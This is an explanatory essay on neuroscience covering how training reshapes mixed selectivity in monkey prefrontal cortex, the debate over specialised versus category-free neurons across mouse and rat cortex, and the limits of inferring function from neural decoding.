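The monkeys only had to keep their eyes on a fixed point, without making any choice. The researchers measured learning by how often a monkey gave up on a trial by looking away once it could tell from the shape that no reward was coming. Over the sessions, the monkeys increasingly abandoned unrewarded trials rather than rewarded ones (r = 0.56). They also became worse at this just after the colour had changed from one trial to the next, but not after the shape had changed. They had apparently come to treat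 the colour as a cue to which shape would be rewarded, much like a context.

In the first experiment, the rule the monkeys learned was the exclusive-or of colour and shape. The relation between colour, shape and reward stayed the same throughout, so no variable indicated which of two rules applied. Decoding the exclusive-or means reading out whether the pair on the screen predicts a reward. The context in the second experiment is closer to goal information in the sense used so far.

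### Random and minimal selectivity

Let c be +1 for blue and −1 for green, s be +1 for a square and −1 for a diamond, and x = c × s, which is +1 when a reward is coming. A neuron's firing, measured from its average, is then

β_c c + β_s s + β_x x,

and the three weights place the neuron as a point in a space with one axis for colour, one for shape and one for the exclusive-or. Wójcik and colleagues compared two hypotheses about how the neurons spread out in this space. In the random model they form a round cloud, so that every combination of weights is equally likely in every direction. In the minimal model they all lie along the x axis.

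A neuron on the x axis has nonlinear mixed selectivity for colour and shape, since no weighted sum of c and s gives x. Under minimal selectivity, every neuron carries this same mixture, which is the one variable the task needs, so the population has not returned to separate colour cells and shape cells.

John Duncan's 2001 adaptive coding account inspired the minimal model. Duncan, a co-author of the 2026 paper, proposed that prefrontal neurons adjust their tuning to whatever is relevant to the current task. Wójcik and colleagues suggest that a population might end up this way because firing uses energy. Averaged over the four pairs, a neuron's squared deviation from its average rate is β_c² + β_s² + β_x². Only the last term helps a decoder that has to report x. A colour or shape signal in the decoder's weighted sum would push the answer in the right direction on half the trials and in the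 wrong direction on the other half, so the best decoder cancels both, and the energy used on them is wasted. If the three weights are equally large, two thirds of the squared deviation comes from signals that the decoder has to cancel. Putting the same total into x alone would multiply the useful signal by √3, or about 1.7.

Johnston and colleagues found that mixed codes used less energy than pure ones for the same accuracy, but their codes had to keep every condition apart. Here a population only has to tell rewarded pairs from unrewarded ones, so the energy argument need not contradict their result.

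To check the argument, Wójcik and colleagues trained simple networks of 400 units to predict the reward, with and without a penalty on squared firing rates. The units developed randomly mixed selectivity without the penalty and converged on the minimal pattern when the penalty was strong. Because the networks received x as an input, the simulation shows how a penalty on activity removes irrelevant signals, but not how a network would compute the exclusive-or. Wójcik and colleagues add that noise or a network's starting weights might produce a similar pattern without any pressure to save energy.

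The two models also differ in what carries over to new conditions. With squares, changing the colour from green to blue moves the activity by the colour effect plus the x effect. With diamonds, it moves the activity by the colour effect minus the x effect. If C and X are the sizes of these effects across the population, and the two effects point in unrelated directions, the cosine between the two steps is

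(C² − X²) / (C² + X²).

In the random model, C equals X and the cosine is 0, so a colour decoder trained on squares is at chance on diamonds. In the minimal model, C is 0 and the cosine is −1, so the same decoder gets every diamond trial wrong. It outputs "blue" whenever a reward is coming, because blue predicts reward on squares, but green predicts reward on diamonds. An exclusive-or decoder trained on squares is perfect on diamonds in the minimal model and at chance in the random one.

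### From stage 1 to stage 4

The first experiment yielded 376 neurons from the lateral prefrontal cortex. The researchers divided each monkey's sessions into four stages of learning and pooled the two animals within each stage. In stage 1, a linear decoder could read the colour, the shape and the exclusive-or, as the random model predicts. Random mixing alone makes the exclusive-or readable, so this early result is not evidence that the monkeys had learned the rule.

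By stage 4, decoding accuracy had fallen for colour (p = 0.029), shape (p < 0.001) and the irrelevant width (p = 0.032), but had not changed significantly for the exclusive-or (p = 0.81). Shattering dimensionality had also fallen (p = 0.01). The direction along which average activity varied most accounted for 47% of the variance at the start and 58% at the end.

The spread of the neurons' weights changed in the same way. In stage 1 it was statistically indistinguishable from the random model, and by stage 4 it had moved reliably away from that model and towards the minimal one. Noise in the estimated weights scatters neurons along all three axes, which makes any population look more random than it is. Wójcik and colleagues simulated various levels of this noise and found that their regression could still recover the underlying pattern.

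These results don't establish the energy argument. The researchers rescaled each neuron's firing to a common average and spread within its session, so the analyses can't show whether total firing fell as the monkeys learned. They also excluded every trial on which a monkey broke fixation, and the monkeys abandoned more of the unrewarded trials this way as training went on. In the unrewarded trials that remained, the monkeys may have been paying less attention to the pictures, which could by itself weaken the colour and shape signals late in training.

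The exclusive-or also generalized much better between conditions after learning. But a monkey that has learned the rule expects a reward whenever x is +1, so a general signal of reward expectation, or of preparation to drink, would produce the same result without any abstract code for the rule.

### New colours for an old rule

The second experiment removed this confound. The researchers added two new colours, pink and khaki, which were related to the shapes in the same way as blue and green. Each colour now belonged to one of two contexts, depending on which shape was rewarded after it, and to either the familiar or the new pair. They analysed the half second before the shape appeared, when the monkey knew the context but couldn't yet know whether a reward was coming. Only the context mattered then, not whether the colour was old or new.

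Across 356 neurons, decoding of the colour set and of its interaction with context fell with learning, while decoding of context held steady. Selectivity changed less directly than in the first experiment. In stage 1, many neurons responded strongly to whether the colours were old or new, which Wójcik and colleagues interpret as a novelty effect. In stage 2, the population looked randomly mixed, and it moved towards minimal selectivity only in stages 3 and 4.

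Because the monkeys saw both colour sets in the same session, the researchers could compare each neuron's preference between the contexts under the old colours with its preference under the new ones. The correlation between the two preferences was −0.15 in stage 1, not significantly different from zero, and 0.37 in stage 4. The stage 4 correlation is still modest for single cells, since one preference predicts only about 14% of the variation in the other. Across the population, however, a decoder trained on one colour set could by stage 4 decode context from the other about as well as a decoder trained and tested on the same set. Ordinary decoding of context was no better in stage 4 than in stage 1, so learning changed the format of the context signal without strengthening it.

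The monkeys also took less time to learn to give up on unrewarded trials with the new colours than they had with blue and green. Wójcik and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the monkeys reusing what they had already learned. The context code probably doesn't explain the head start, because it carried over only weakly in the first sessions. The exclusive-or code is a more likely explanation, because it carried over almost from the start. But the monkeys' familiarity with the shapes and their weeks of practice with trials of this kind could also have helped.

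The researchers moved their electrodes before every session to pick up new cells. The correlation of 0.37 compares the same neurons under two sets of colours, but the rise from −0.15 compares different neurons at different times. The data therefore show that the population changed, but they can't show that individual neurons gave up their old tuning, which is what adaptive coding claims. The changes also took weeks, whereas under adaptive coding an animal's neurons would have to change what they favour within minutes when it switches tasks from one block to the next.

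### One cell, two labels

*Emergence of Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in Prefrontal Cortex after Training* (Dang, Jaffe and colleagues, 2021) seems to show the opposite. The study tested whether nonlinear mixing increases when monkeys learn to compare two pictures. Before training, the monkeys watched a pair of squares in the same place or in opposite places, or a pair of shapes that were the same or different. After training, they had to report with an eye movement whether the pair matched. The researchers classified each neuron by its response to the second picture, to whether that picture matched the first, and to the interaction between these two factors.

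In the 2020 preprint of the study, the share of nonlinear mixed neurons for locations, measured while the second picture was on the screen, rose from 6.2% to 12.3%, and the estimated dimensionality rose from 5.7 to 10.3. For shapes, the share (5.8% to 6.7%) and the dimensionality hardly changed, but the share of neurons that responded to only one variable grew from 9.0% to 22.6% in the delay after the second picture.

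The disagreement is partly about labels. Suppose each picture has one of two values, coded +1 or −1, with p for the first picture and q for the second. The pictures match when m = p × q is +1. Wójcik and colleagues use p, q and their product as axes, while Dang and colleagues use q, m and their product. Since q × m = q × p × q = p, the interaction in each analysis is a simple variable in the other.

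| The neuron's firing depends on | In the axes of Wójcik and colleagues | In the axes of Dang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The first picture | pure | nonlinear mixed |
| The second picture | pure | pure |
| Whether the pictures match | nonlinear mixed | pure |

A population that learns to signal only a match therefore moves towards nonlinear mixing by one measure and away from it by the other. Once this is taken into account, the two analyses agree for shapes. Wójcik and colleagues reanalysed recordings from the same laboratory's shape task and found a shift towards minimal selectivity, with neurons favouring the match signal. In Dang and colleagues' terms, that is a rise in single-variable neurons. *Anterior-posterior gradient of plasticity in primate prefrontal cortex* likewise reports that the difference in firing between matching and non-matching pictures grew with training. Correct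 reports of a match and of a non-match both earned a reward, so expecting a reward can't explain the match signal in these tasks.

The result for locations is harder to reconcile. Some of the new "mixed" neurons may simply be storing the location of the first square, which a trained monkey has more reason to remember, and better memory for that location would also raise the dimensionality. But this can't fully explain the result. Dang and colleagues also compared how neurons responded to the same location when it came first and when it came second, using only trials on which the squares matched. The mixed share in the delay period rose from 2.1% to 6.2%, which is a real increase, though 6.2% is close to the 5% that the test would let through by chance. So training expanded the code somewhat for locations but not for shapes, and nobody has a firm explanation of the difference.

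Harder tasks did not reliably increase the mixing either. When the monkeys had to remember a shape and its location together, 4.4% of neurons mixed shape with match status, compared with 4.1% when they had to remember the shape alone. Dang and colleagues also did not find that nonlinear mixing predicted whether a monkey would answer correctly.

### Learning that adds mixtures

A third prediction comes from the two-object memory tasks, recall and recognition. *Hebbian Learning in a Random Network Captures Selectivity Properties* (2017), by Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues, develops their earlier analysis of recordings from these tasks into a full model. Of the 90 neurons with enough data, 77 responded to at least one variable on its own and 46 to at least one combination of variables. More neurons (59) responded to the task than to any other single variable, even though the monkeys didn't need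 to remember which task they were in, since the test display showed it.

In the model, each prefrontal cell starts with random connections from inputs that represent the task and the objects. Lindsay and colleagues had found in an earlier analysis that random connections alone produce too little mixed selectivity, so they strengthened the inputs that already drove each cell most and weakened the rest, keeping the total input constant. A few steps of this Hebbian learning raised the share of cells with mixed selectivity to the level in the recordings.

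Learning protects mixtures from noise. Suppose a neuron receives weights of 1 and 2 from the two values of one variable, and 1 and 2 from the two values of another. One value of each variable is active on any trial, so the total input is 2, 3, 3 or 4. If the neuron fires when the total exceeds 3.9, it responds to only one combination of values, but a disturbance of just over 0.1 can silence it. If Hebbian learning runs to completion, the weights become 0, 3, 0 and 3, which have the same sum. The totals become 0, 3, 3 and 6, and only a disturbance of more than 0.9 can change the response.

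Lindsay and colleagues predict that training increases the number of mixed neurons and slightly reduces the number of pure ones. Under the labels Wójcik and colleagues use, roughly this happened in the monkeys watching colours and shapes, whose neurons lost their colour and shape signals and kept the exclusive-or. The Hebbian and minimal models differ in how varied the cells' preferences become. In the Hebbian model, each cell strengthens the inputs it received by chance, so different cells come to favour different combinations and every variable becomes easier to decode. In the minimal model, all the cells favour the same combination and dimensionality falls.

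The difference may come from the tasks. A monkey that has to recall two objects in order needs both of them, so saving energy gives it no reason to drop either. Colour and shape were useful to the other monkeys only in combination. The Hebbian rule also has no term for reward or for the energy used in firing, so it can't discard a strong signal because it is useless. Lindsay and colleagues acknowledge that another group's recordings are evidence against their version. In those recordings, training made it much easier to read whether two pictures matched but slightly harder to read which pictures they were. Lindsay and colleagues inferred the random starting point because all their own data came from trained animals, but the stage 1 recordings offer some independent support for it.

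### What the training demanded

Mixed selectivity in mice also depends on what the animal has to do. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* compared two groups of mice that ran through the same maze and saw the same cues. One group had learned to choose a turn by combining a remembered cue with a visible one, while the other did not have to choose. The paper concluded that mixed neurons in the posterior cortex emerged through learning the task, not from seeing the cues alone.

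Wójcik and colleagues suggest that training history also explains why activity in their monkeys ended up low-dimensional, while activity in the monkeys from the recall and recognition experiment reached the maximum of 24 dimensions. Their monkeys faced the whole task from the first day and did no other. Many other experimenters teach a task in pieces or alternate between blocks with different demands, so information that is useless in one block becomes useful in the next and is worth keeping. This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it by training another group of monkeys on the same rule in a different way. *Prefrontal Mechanisms of Training in Working Memory* (Jaffe, 2026) describes recordings from electrodes left in place in four monkeys while they learned rules about locations and objects. In both tasks, the signals for different task variables moved apart as training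 went on. This is consistent with a shift towards more orderly codes, but it doesn't show that the irrelevant signals faded.

How entangled goal information is therefore depends on when in training someone measures it and on what else the system has had to learn. A context readout fitted to blue and green would have worked poorly on pink and khaki in the first sessions and well a few weeks later, even though the context was equally easy to decode at both times. The context became disentangled partly because the other signals faded, so a monkey that suddenly needed the width of the shapes in week five would have had less of that information in its prefrontal cortex than in week one.

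## The dispute over specialised neurons

If the prefrontal cortex had a group of neurons devoted to the current rule, an experimenter could silence that group and see how the animal behaved without it. If every neuron carries its own mixture of signals, there is no such group, and changing the rule signal alone requires a particular pattern of increases and decreases in activity across many cells. Neuroscientists call a population categorical when its neurons fall into distinct groups, and they have disagreed for more than a decade about whether the cortex is categorical or category-free. Lorenzo Posani, who helped organise a packed conference session on the question in 2023, recalled in The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories* that the question was "anything but settled".

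### Orbitofrontal neurons with one variable each

Hirokawa, Vaughan and colleagues (2019), in *Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables*, made a strong case for specialised neurons. They recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex of rats, a frontal region above the eye sockets, while the animals made decisions that depended on both a perceptual judgement and the rewards on offer. They grouped the neurons by the similarity of their responses, without specifying in advance which variables the groups should represent, and found distinct groups. Each group's response profile matched one variable in a simple model of the rats' choices, such as the rat's confidence in its decision.

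These neurons are specialised for the variables of a model, which may differ from the variables an experimenter controls. Confidence, for example, rises with the strength of the evidence when the choice is correct and falls when the choice is wrong. A confidence neuron is therefore classified as pure if the regression includes confidence, but as nonlinearly mixed if it includes only the evidence and the outcome. The choice of variables also changed how neurons were classified in the monkeys that compared pictures.

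Hirokawa and colleagues also linked function to anatomy. They found that orbitofrontal neurons that send their axons to the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps select actions, carried a single variable, integrated value, over time. This is roughly the reward a rat can expect from its choice, and the neurons fired more when the expected reward was low, according to Medical Xpress' *Key mystery about how the brain produces cognition is finally understood* (2019). In that article, Adam Kepecs, the senior researcher, concluded that "there might be an anatomical logic that's part of this functional logic". Onken, Xie and colleagues also argue, in *Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex*, that orbitofrontal neurons divide into categories. However, value and confidence are not goal information, because neither indicates which rule applies.

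Raposo, Kaufman and Churchland (2014) had found no such groups in the rat's posterior parietal cortex, which receives input from several senses. In *A category-free neural population supports evolving demands during decision-making*, they recorded from rats that made decisions about sights and sounds. They designed new tests for whether neurons cluster by tuning more than chance would predict, and found that sensitivity to the task variables was distributed randomly across the neurons. The population's activity also varied along different directions in activity space during decisions than during movement, so one set of neurons could serve both stages.

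Both results could be right, since the recordings were made in different brain areas during different tasks. The results also depend on which neurons are recorded. Liam Paninski, a statistician at Columbia University, told The Transmitter that lowering a single electrode into the brain can miss a specialised cell's quieter neighbours, which respond to a range of stimuli.

Choosing neurons after the recording can have a similar effect. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* analyses a model network twice. The strict analysis includes a neuron only if one of two variables explains at least half of the variation in its firing (R² ≥ 0.5), while the lenient one accepts an R² of 0.005. The strict analysis tests for categorical coding among the most specialised neurons, but part of its result follows from the selection rule. If two variables are uncorrelated, the shares of variation they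 explain can't add up to more than 1. A neuron with 0.7 for one variable has at most 0.3 for the other, so nearly every neuron that passes must favour one variable, even if the full population varies continuously.

### The same geometry with and without groups

In *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries*, Kaufman, Benna and colleagues (2022) distinguish whether neurons form groups from how many dimensions the population's activity fills, two properties that the dispute had tended to treat as one. Activity can be low- or high-dimensional whether or not the neurons form groups, as the earlier example with a rule r and a picture s shows. The team included Kaufman and Churchland from the rat parietal study and Rigotti and Fusi from the memory-task analysis.

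| | Two dimensions | Three dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Categorical | Half the neurons fire at r, half at s | A third fire at r, a third at s, a third at r × s |
| Category-free | Each neuron fires at αr + βs, with its own α and β | Each neuron fires at αr + βs + γ(r × s), with its own α, β and γ |

A linear decoder can work almost equally well on the two codes in a column. Suppose first that, of 200 neurons, 100 fire at r and 100 at s. Switching the rule changes the activity of 100 neurons by one unit each, so the squared distance between the patterns for the two rules is 100. The same holds for the two pictures, and the rule and picture steps are at right angles. Now suppose that each of the 200 neurons has its own α and β, drawn independently with mean zero and mean square one half, plus enough baseline firing to keep its rate positive. The squared distance between the rules is the sum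 of the α² values, which is again about 100, and the squared distance between the pictures is also about 100. The angle between the two steps is typically within about four degrees of a right angle. The patterns therefore form nearly the same square in both populations, so the rule can be decoded about equally well, and a rule decoder trained on one picture works about equally well on the other.

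Signals in real neural populations can also be separable without the neurons forming distinct groups. *The geometry of cognition* (2026) describes recordings from a somatosensory area and a premotor area in which different kinds of signal occupied distinct subspaces, while the response profiles of single neurons formed a continuum. The evidence for the continuum comes partly from a method that projects high-dimensional profiles onto two dimensions, which can distort the distances between them.

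If a population consists of k groups of identically tuned neurons, its activity can span at most k dimensions, because copies of a neuron add none. The population would need at least 23 such groups to reach the maximum dimensionality for the 24 conditions of the recall and recognition tasks. A category-free population reaches it more easily because its nonlinear neurons all differ.

The two kinds of population differ far more when someone intervenes. In the categorical example, silencing the 100 rule neurons removes all the distance between the rules and leaves the pictures exactly as far apart as before. In the category-free example, if the weights follow a bell curve, silencing the 100 neurons with the largest rule weights, positive or negative, removes about 93% of the squared distance between the rules. It also removes about half of the squared distance between the pictures, because those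 neurons carry picture signal too. Silencing a set of cells can't remove the rule cleanly from such a population, but a patterned change in activity along the rule's direction still can.

Groups may also save energy. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2022) proves, under certain assumptions, that a network which keeps its firing low and never negative will represent separate factors in separate neurons. The two mixed neurons n1 = r + s and n2 = 1 + r − s show why. If we scale their firing down so that the four conditions form a square with sides of length 1, their summed squared firing averages 1.5 over those conditions. Two pure neurons that fire at r and s form a square of the same size, but their average is 1. The extra 0.5 comes from the constant 1 in n2, which keeps its firing from falling below zero when picture 1 appears under rule 0.

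### Testing 43 regions with one task

Arguments about energy and flexibility don't settle which arrangement the cortex uses, and results from different laboratories are hard to compare because they use different animals, areas and tasks. Posani, Wang and colleagues avoided this problem in *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, a preprint from November 2024, by analysing recordings that the International Brain Laboratory, a consortium of neuroscience groups, had made in mice performing a single standard task. The preprint analysed 13,733 neurons from 43 cortical regions. The final version, published in *Nature* in July 2026, analysed more than 14,000, according to SciTechDaily's *A Massive Study Reveals the Brain Is Far More Flexible*.

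A mouse saw a picture on the left or right of a screen and turned a wheel to move it to the centre, which earned a drop of water. In some blocks of trials the picture appeared on the left 80% of the time, and in others on the right 80% of the time. When the picture was faint, a mouse could use the block to guess which side it was on. The block is a kind of context, but it isn't goal information, because the correct response to a picture on the left was the same in every block.

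For each neuron, the researchers fitted a regression that predicted its firing over one second from eight variables: the block, the picture's side and contrast, the mouse's choice, the outcome, wheel speed, whisker movement and licking. Each variable had a weight that changed over time. To limit the number of fitted quantities, they built every neuron's weights from the same few time courses. They then summed each weight over time, which gave each neuron a profile of eight numbers, or one point in a space with eight axes. If a region is categorical, its neurons form separate clumps in this space.

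Finding clumps is easy, since a clustering algorithm will divide any cloud of points into groups. Posani and colleagues measured the quality of the groups with the silhouette score. For a neuron whose average distance to its own group is a, and whose distance to the nearest other group is b, the score is

(b − a) / max(a, b).

The silhouette score is near 1 when the groups are tight and far apart, and near 0 for a point on the border between two. But a high score doesn't establish that there are groups. If neurons lie evenly along a line with no gaps, cutting the line in half still gives an average score of about 0.63, because most points are closer to their own half than to the other.

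The researchers therefore compared each region with artificial data built to have no groups. They drew the same number of neurons from a single bell-shaped distribution with the same averages, spreads and correlations as the real profiles, ran the same clustering, and repeated this many times. A region counted as categorical only if its score was significantly higher than those of the artificial populations, after correction for testing many regions. Hirokawa and colleagues had used a similar baseline in the rat study. The baseline was clearly needed in the primary visual cortex, where the algorithm found five groups, some of which also appeared in the artificial data.

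Only three regions passed: the primary visual cortex, the primary auditory cortex, and the part of the primary somatosensory cortex that represents the upper limbs. The score relative to the artificial data tended to be lower in regions further from the senses, as ranked by anatomical connections (correlation −0.63). Grouping neurons by their average firing in 16 combinations of conditions, without the regression, gave nearly the same trend (−0.62).

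### Why the exceptions were sensory

Posani and colleagues suggest that primary sensory areas inherit their groups from separate streams of input, and that later areas mix the streams to create more flexible codes. The declining scores are consistent with this, but they did not trace the groups to their inputs.

The groups also don't look like sensory specialists. By removing one variable at a time, the researchers found that the groups in the visual cortex depended on the block, whisker movement, contrast and choice, while those in the auditory cortex depended on reward and whisker movement. The somatosensory groups depended on the wheel and the choice, which is plausible for a region that represents the limbs that turn the wheel. SciTechDaily's description of visual neurons that respond consistently to "particular sensory features" therefore leaves out much of what distinguished the groups.

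*Population encoding of stimulus features along the visual hierarchy* reports a conflicting result, that 640 neurons in the primary visual cortex were spread along a continuum "rather than clustered". The conflict may arise because that analysis compared neurons by their selectivity for moving patterns and their response timing, so it would have missed groups that depend on movement or choice. Posani and colleagues also note that even their significant groups were not well separated.

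When the researchers pooled neurons from several non-categorical regions, they found clear groups in the somatomotor and medial parts of the cortex, with scores about seven and five standard deviations above the artificial data. The cortex as a whole was also categorical, but the pooled prefrontal regions were not. On this evidence, prefrontal neurons lack specialised groups both within a region and across neighbouring ones. Posani compares the overall pattern to a map of voters in which each district leans one way but contains a mix of opinions.

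A neuron's profile also partly indicated its location. Zuckerman Institute's *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades* states that the researchers could identify the part of the cortex a neuron belonged to with "surprising accuracy", but gives no figure. In the preprint, regions with stronger anatomical connections had more similar average profiles (correlation 0.45). Tolossa, in *Neurons throughout the brain embed robust signatures of their anatomical location*, predicted a neuron's location from the statistics of its firing, but a reviewer judged the predictions too inaccurate to rely on in most cases.

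A neuron's region can often be guessed from its weights even if neither region has specialised cells. Suppose the weight for whisker movement averages 0 in one region and 1 in another, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. The weights in each region form a single cluster, and the two clusters overlap heavily. Guessing the region from whether the weight exceeds 0.5 is still right 69% of the time. Using eight variables whose weights each shift a little between regions would make the guesses more accurate.

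### How many distinctions each region supports

Posani and colleagues also tested the ceiling that groups place on dimensionality. They measured dimensionality by the participation ratio, which is low when most of the variation lies along a few directions and high when it is spread evenly over many. For a population with k randomly placed groups and M conditions, they derived a maximum of

M k (1 + σ²)² / (1 + M + k (1 + σ²)²),

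where σ is the spread of neurons within a group relative to the spread of the groups' centres. With 16 conditions and four perfectly tight groups (σ = 0), the maximum is 64/21, or about 3. If neurons vary as much within groups as the centres do (σ = 1), it is 256/33, or about 7.8. A population can therefore have recognisable groups and still fill many dimensions, provided the neurons within each group differ enough.

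The formula depends on the number of conditions a region distinguishes. Using four two-valued variables (the picture's side, its contrast, the block and whisker movement), the researchers defined 16 conditions and merged any pair that a linear decoder could not tell apart. The number of remaining conditions ranged from 5 in one somatosensory region to 16 in the secondary motor cortex, and increased with distance from the senses (correlation 0.74). Across regions, the formula's maximum correlated with the measured participation ratio (correlation 0.72, slope 1.03). Participation ratios were generally lower in primary sensory regions than in cognitive ones, and higher where the neurons were less clustered (correlation −0.75).

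Shattering dimensionality showed no such gradient and was about 0.9 or higher in almost every region, from the primary visual cortex to the anterior cingulate. Posani and colleagues defined it as the fraction of random two-way splits of a region's distinguishable conditions that a linear decoder could read with at least 0.65 accuracy, whereas Bernardi and colleagues had averaged the decoder's accuracy across splits.

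This number is easy to overinterpret. A region that distinguishes only five conditions has ten ways to split them into groups of two and three, while 16 conditions allow 6,435 equal splits, so two regions can both score 0.9 while one supports far more distinctions than the other. The threshold of 0.65 is also lenient. A decoder that classifies 11 of 16 equally common conditions correctly has an accuracy of 0.69, so a split can pass without a boundary that separates the two groups. The result does rule out regions whose conditions line up along one direction, because they would fail most splits. It is weaker evidence that all the conditions are as freely separable as the corners of the tetrahedron.

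High shattering dimensionality can coexist with distinct groups of neurons, as it did in the three sensory regions, so it isn't direct evidence for or against specialised cells. It is one more reason to treat successful decoding of goal information as a weak guide to which variables matter to the brain.

### What one simple task can show

Mice in the standard task follow one rule throughout training, and Posani and colleagues note that they are often over-trained. If cortical neurons form specialised groups only when an animal has to keep several tasks apart, recordings from these mice would not show them. Artificial networks offer some support for this idea, since they can require specialised groups for complex tasks but not for simple ones. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* suggests that over-trained animals that see few types of trial may solve a task by matching each trial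 to one of a few remembered cases, which favours mixing. Training can also push neurons towards one shared variable, as in the monkeys of *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, so whether neurons appear specialised may depend on when in training they are recorded.

The clustering test also covered only about twenty of the 43 regions, because Posani and colleagues required at least 50 neurons per region whose firing the regression predicted well enough. One of the regions tested, part of the mouse orbitofrontal cortex, did not qualify as categorical. This is the closest the study comes to a direct test of the rat result, but the mice had no reason to weigh reward size against their confidence, so neurons specialised for integrated value might have had nothing distinctive to signal.

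A region that doesn't beat the artificial data could still have groups. The regression explained an average of 16% of the variation in a neuron's firing from trial to trial, so each profile is an uncertain estimate. Two equal groups blur into a single hump once the error in the profiles exceeds half the distance between the groups. The researchers also included only eight variables, so neurons that specialise in something else, such as the mouse's confidence, would look like weakly tuned generalists.

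Posani and colleagues leave several of these possibilities open. Stefano Fusi, one of the senior researchers, told The Transmitter that neurons might respond differently in emotional, real-world situations, where chemical signals that alter the state of whole circuits play a larger role. He accepts that specialised neurons exist, but told the Zuckerman Institute, "We're saying they are the exceptions". The team is now working with Ueli Rutishauser's group to look for the same pattern in humans.

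### Specialised outputs from a mixed population

A small output pathway could carry a clean goal signal even if nearly all the neurons around it have mixed selectivity. Suppose a region has 1,000 neurons, of which 950 mix the rule with the picture and 50 send axons to the striatum. If each of those 50 sums its inputs with weights that cancel the picture, as (n1 + n2 − 1) / 2 did in the three-neuron example, it fires at the rate r. The output neurons then act as linear decoders built into the circuit, and the striatum receives the rule alone, although the other 950 neurons don't signal it unambiguously.

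A survey of the region could easily miss this arrangement, because a random sample of 50 neurons would include only two or three of the output cells on average, too few to form a convincing group. The preprint's analysis didn't identify neurons by where their axons go, so it can't exclude such pathways. Hirokawa and colleagues could find one because they separated the neurons that project to the striatum from the rest before comparing their responses.

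Such a pathway would make the goal easier to change as well as to read. Raising the firing of the 50 output neurons would give the striatum the signal for rule 1 while the other 950 neurons still represented rule 0 and the picture. The goal would be entangled at the level of single neurons within the region but functionally separable in its output. The output neurons would need to have little influence on their neighbours, because any axon branches feeding back into the region would spread the change to the mixed cells. The striatum would also have to combine the rule nonlinearly with information about the picture, as n3 did in the three-neuron example.

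A region can deliver a clean rule signal without specialised output neurons. Its axons can carry mixtures, and a receiving neuron can extract the rule by weighting them suitably. The separation then exists only in the connections onto that neuron, so silencing the pathway removes the picture signal along with the rule. Anne Churchland, who worked on the rat parietal study and helped collect the mouse recordings, argued in The Transmitter that a less structured brain is easier to build because it doesn't need "precise targeting of axons", which a dedicated rule pathway would require.

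In *Cognition and the single neuron*, Christensen, Ott and Kepecs (2022) contrast two approaches to frontal activity that they call "successful yet seemingly incompatible", and their title suggests that cell types are central to reconciling them. The argument that cell types matter for goal information still rests on an analogy with integrated value. Testing it would require recording from prefrontal neurons with known projection targets while animals switch between rules.

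## Whether the decoded goal drives behaviour

An experimenter fits a decoder's weights using the correct answers, and the animal's brain may have no neuron with similar weights. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) build on this point to reject what they call the "decoder's dictum". The dictum holds that if we can decode information from neural activity, we have strong evidence about what that activity represents. They think this is false because a decoder will use any difference between the conditions, and the brain may rely on a different one.

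Their examples come mostly from functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. A linear decoder can tell from voxels in the primary visual cortex which way a striped pattern was tilted, but nobody is sure how. The columns of cells that prefer one tilt are about 2 mm wide in humans, narrower than a typical voxel, so the voxels should blur them together. The decoder might be using slight unevenness in how voxels sample the columns, a bias in the brain's map of the visual field, or responses to the edges of the pattern. The neurons there certainly represent tilt, but the decoder may be using something other than that representation.

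Decoding accuracy can also rank brain areas wrongly. In one experiment, a decoder identified the direction of motion with 86% accuracy from the primary visual cortex and 65% from the motion area MT and its neighbours, although most MT cells encode direction and fewer than half of the cells in the primary visual cortex are sensitive to motion. A decoder can also fail when the information is present. In one region of the macaque brain that responds to faces, single neurons strongly encode the identity of a face, but a decoder working from brain scans could not recover it.

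The prefrontal recordings in monkeys measure the spikes of individual cells or small clusters, so they don't have the voxel problem. But the objection still applies without blurring, because the experimenter supplies the decoder's weights.

### What linear readability is worth

Ritchie and colleagues also reconstruct the best defence of the dictum. The brain has to read its own signals, and a single neuron could perform linear decoding in one step, so some researchers call linearly decodable information "explicit".

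This is a reasonable argument that the information is usable, but it sets a low standard for usability. Ritchie and colleagues call linear classifiers "informationally greedy", and the memory-task recordings support this description: every possible labelling of the conditions was usable in this sense, though very few were useful to the monkey.

Even when neurons that carry the rule connect to a later cell, the rule may not affect that cell's firing. In the three-neuron example, suppose a later cell receives input from n1 and n2 and fires at n1 − n2 plus a constant. The subtraction cancels the rule, so the cell's firing depends only on the picture, although its inputs carry both. To know whether the rule affects a later cell, we would need the weights that cell gives its inputs, and recordings of the sending population don't contain them. A rule can also affect behaviour without being linearly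 readable, because a circuit with an intermediate layer can extract a rule that no single weighted sum separates.

Tying decoding to performance can strengthen the case that a decoded signal drives behaviour. Ritchie and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged shapes in a scanner. A decoder could read the shape category from early visual cortex and from a later area, the lateral occipital complex, but the later area was the only one where decoding succeeded on correct trials and failed on incorrect ones. This suggests that the later area's signal guides the judgement. The inference has the same logic as the comparison of correct and error trials in monkeys performing recall, and the same weakness, since the information in a region can vary with the information the brain is using without being used itself.

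Ritchie and colleagues would accept a stricter link between activity and behaviour, in which the geometry of the activity predicts behaviour through a psychological model. If a decoder's boundary resembles the criterion a person uses to decide, the person should respond faster when the activity lies further from that boundary, and experiments on object recognition found this. Reaction times also matched the geometry in two monkeys following a stay-or-shift rule. By this standard, that match is better evidence than decoding accuracy, though the effects were small. But a neuron that copied the rule signal, including its trial-to-trial fluctuations, would pass the test even if it connected to nothing. An experiment would have to change the activity to rule this out.

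### People who know the rule and don't follow it

Brain injury changes prefrontal activity, though crudely. The neuropsychologist Alexander Luria asked patients with frontal damage to raise a hand when a light came on. When it did, a patient might say, "I must raise my hand!" and not move. Another patient, given scissors and string and told not to cut yet, started cutting and kept cutting while agreeing that he wasn't supposed to.

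In *Intelligence and the frontal lobe*, Duncan, Emslie and colleagues (1996) describe goal neglect, in which a person disregards a task requirement that they have understood and remembered. They found it in some healthy people as well as in patients with frontal lobe damage. Neglect was most likely when the task was new, had several requirements at once, and gave little feedback about errors.

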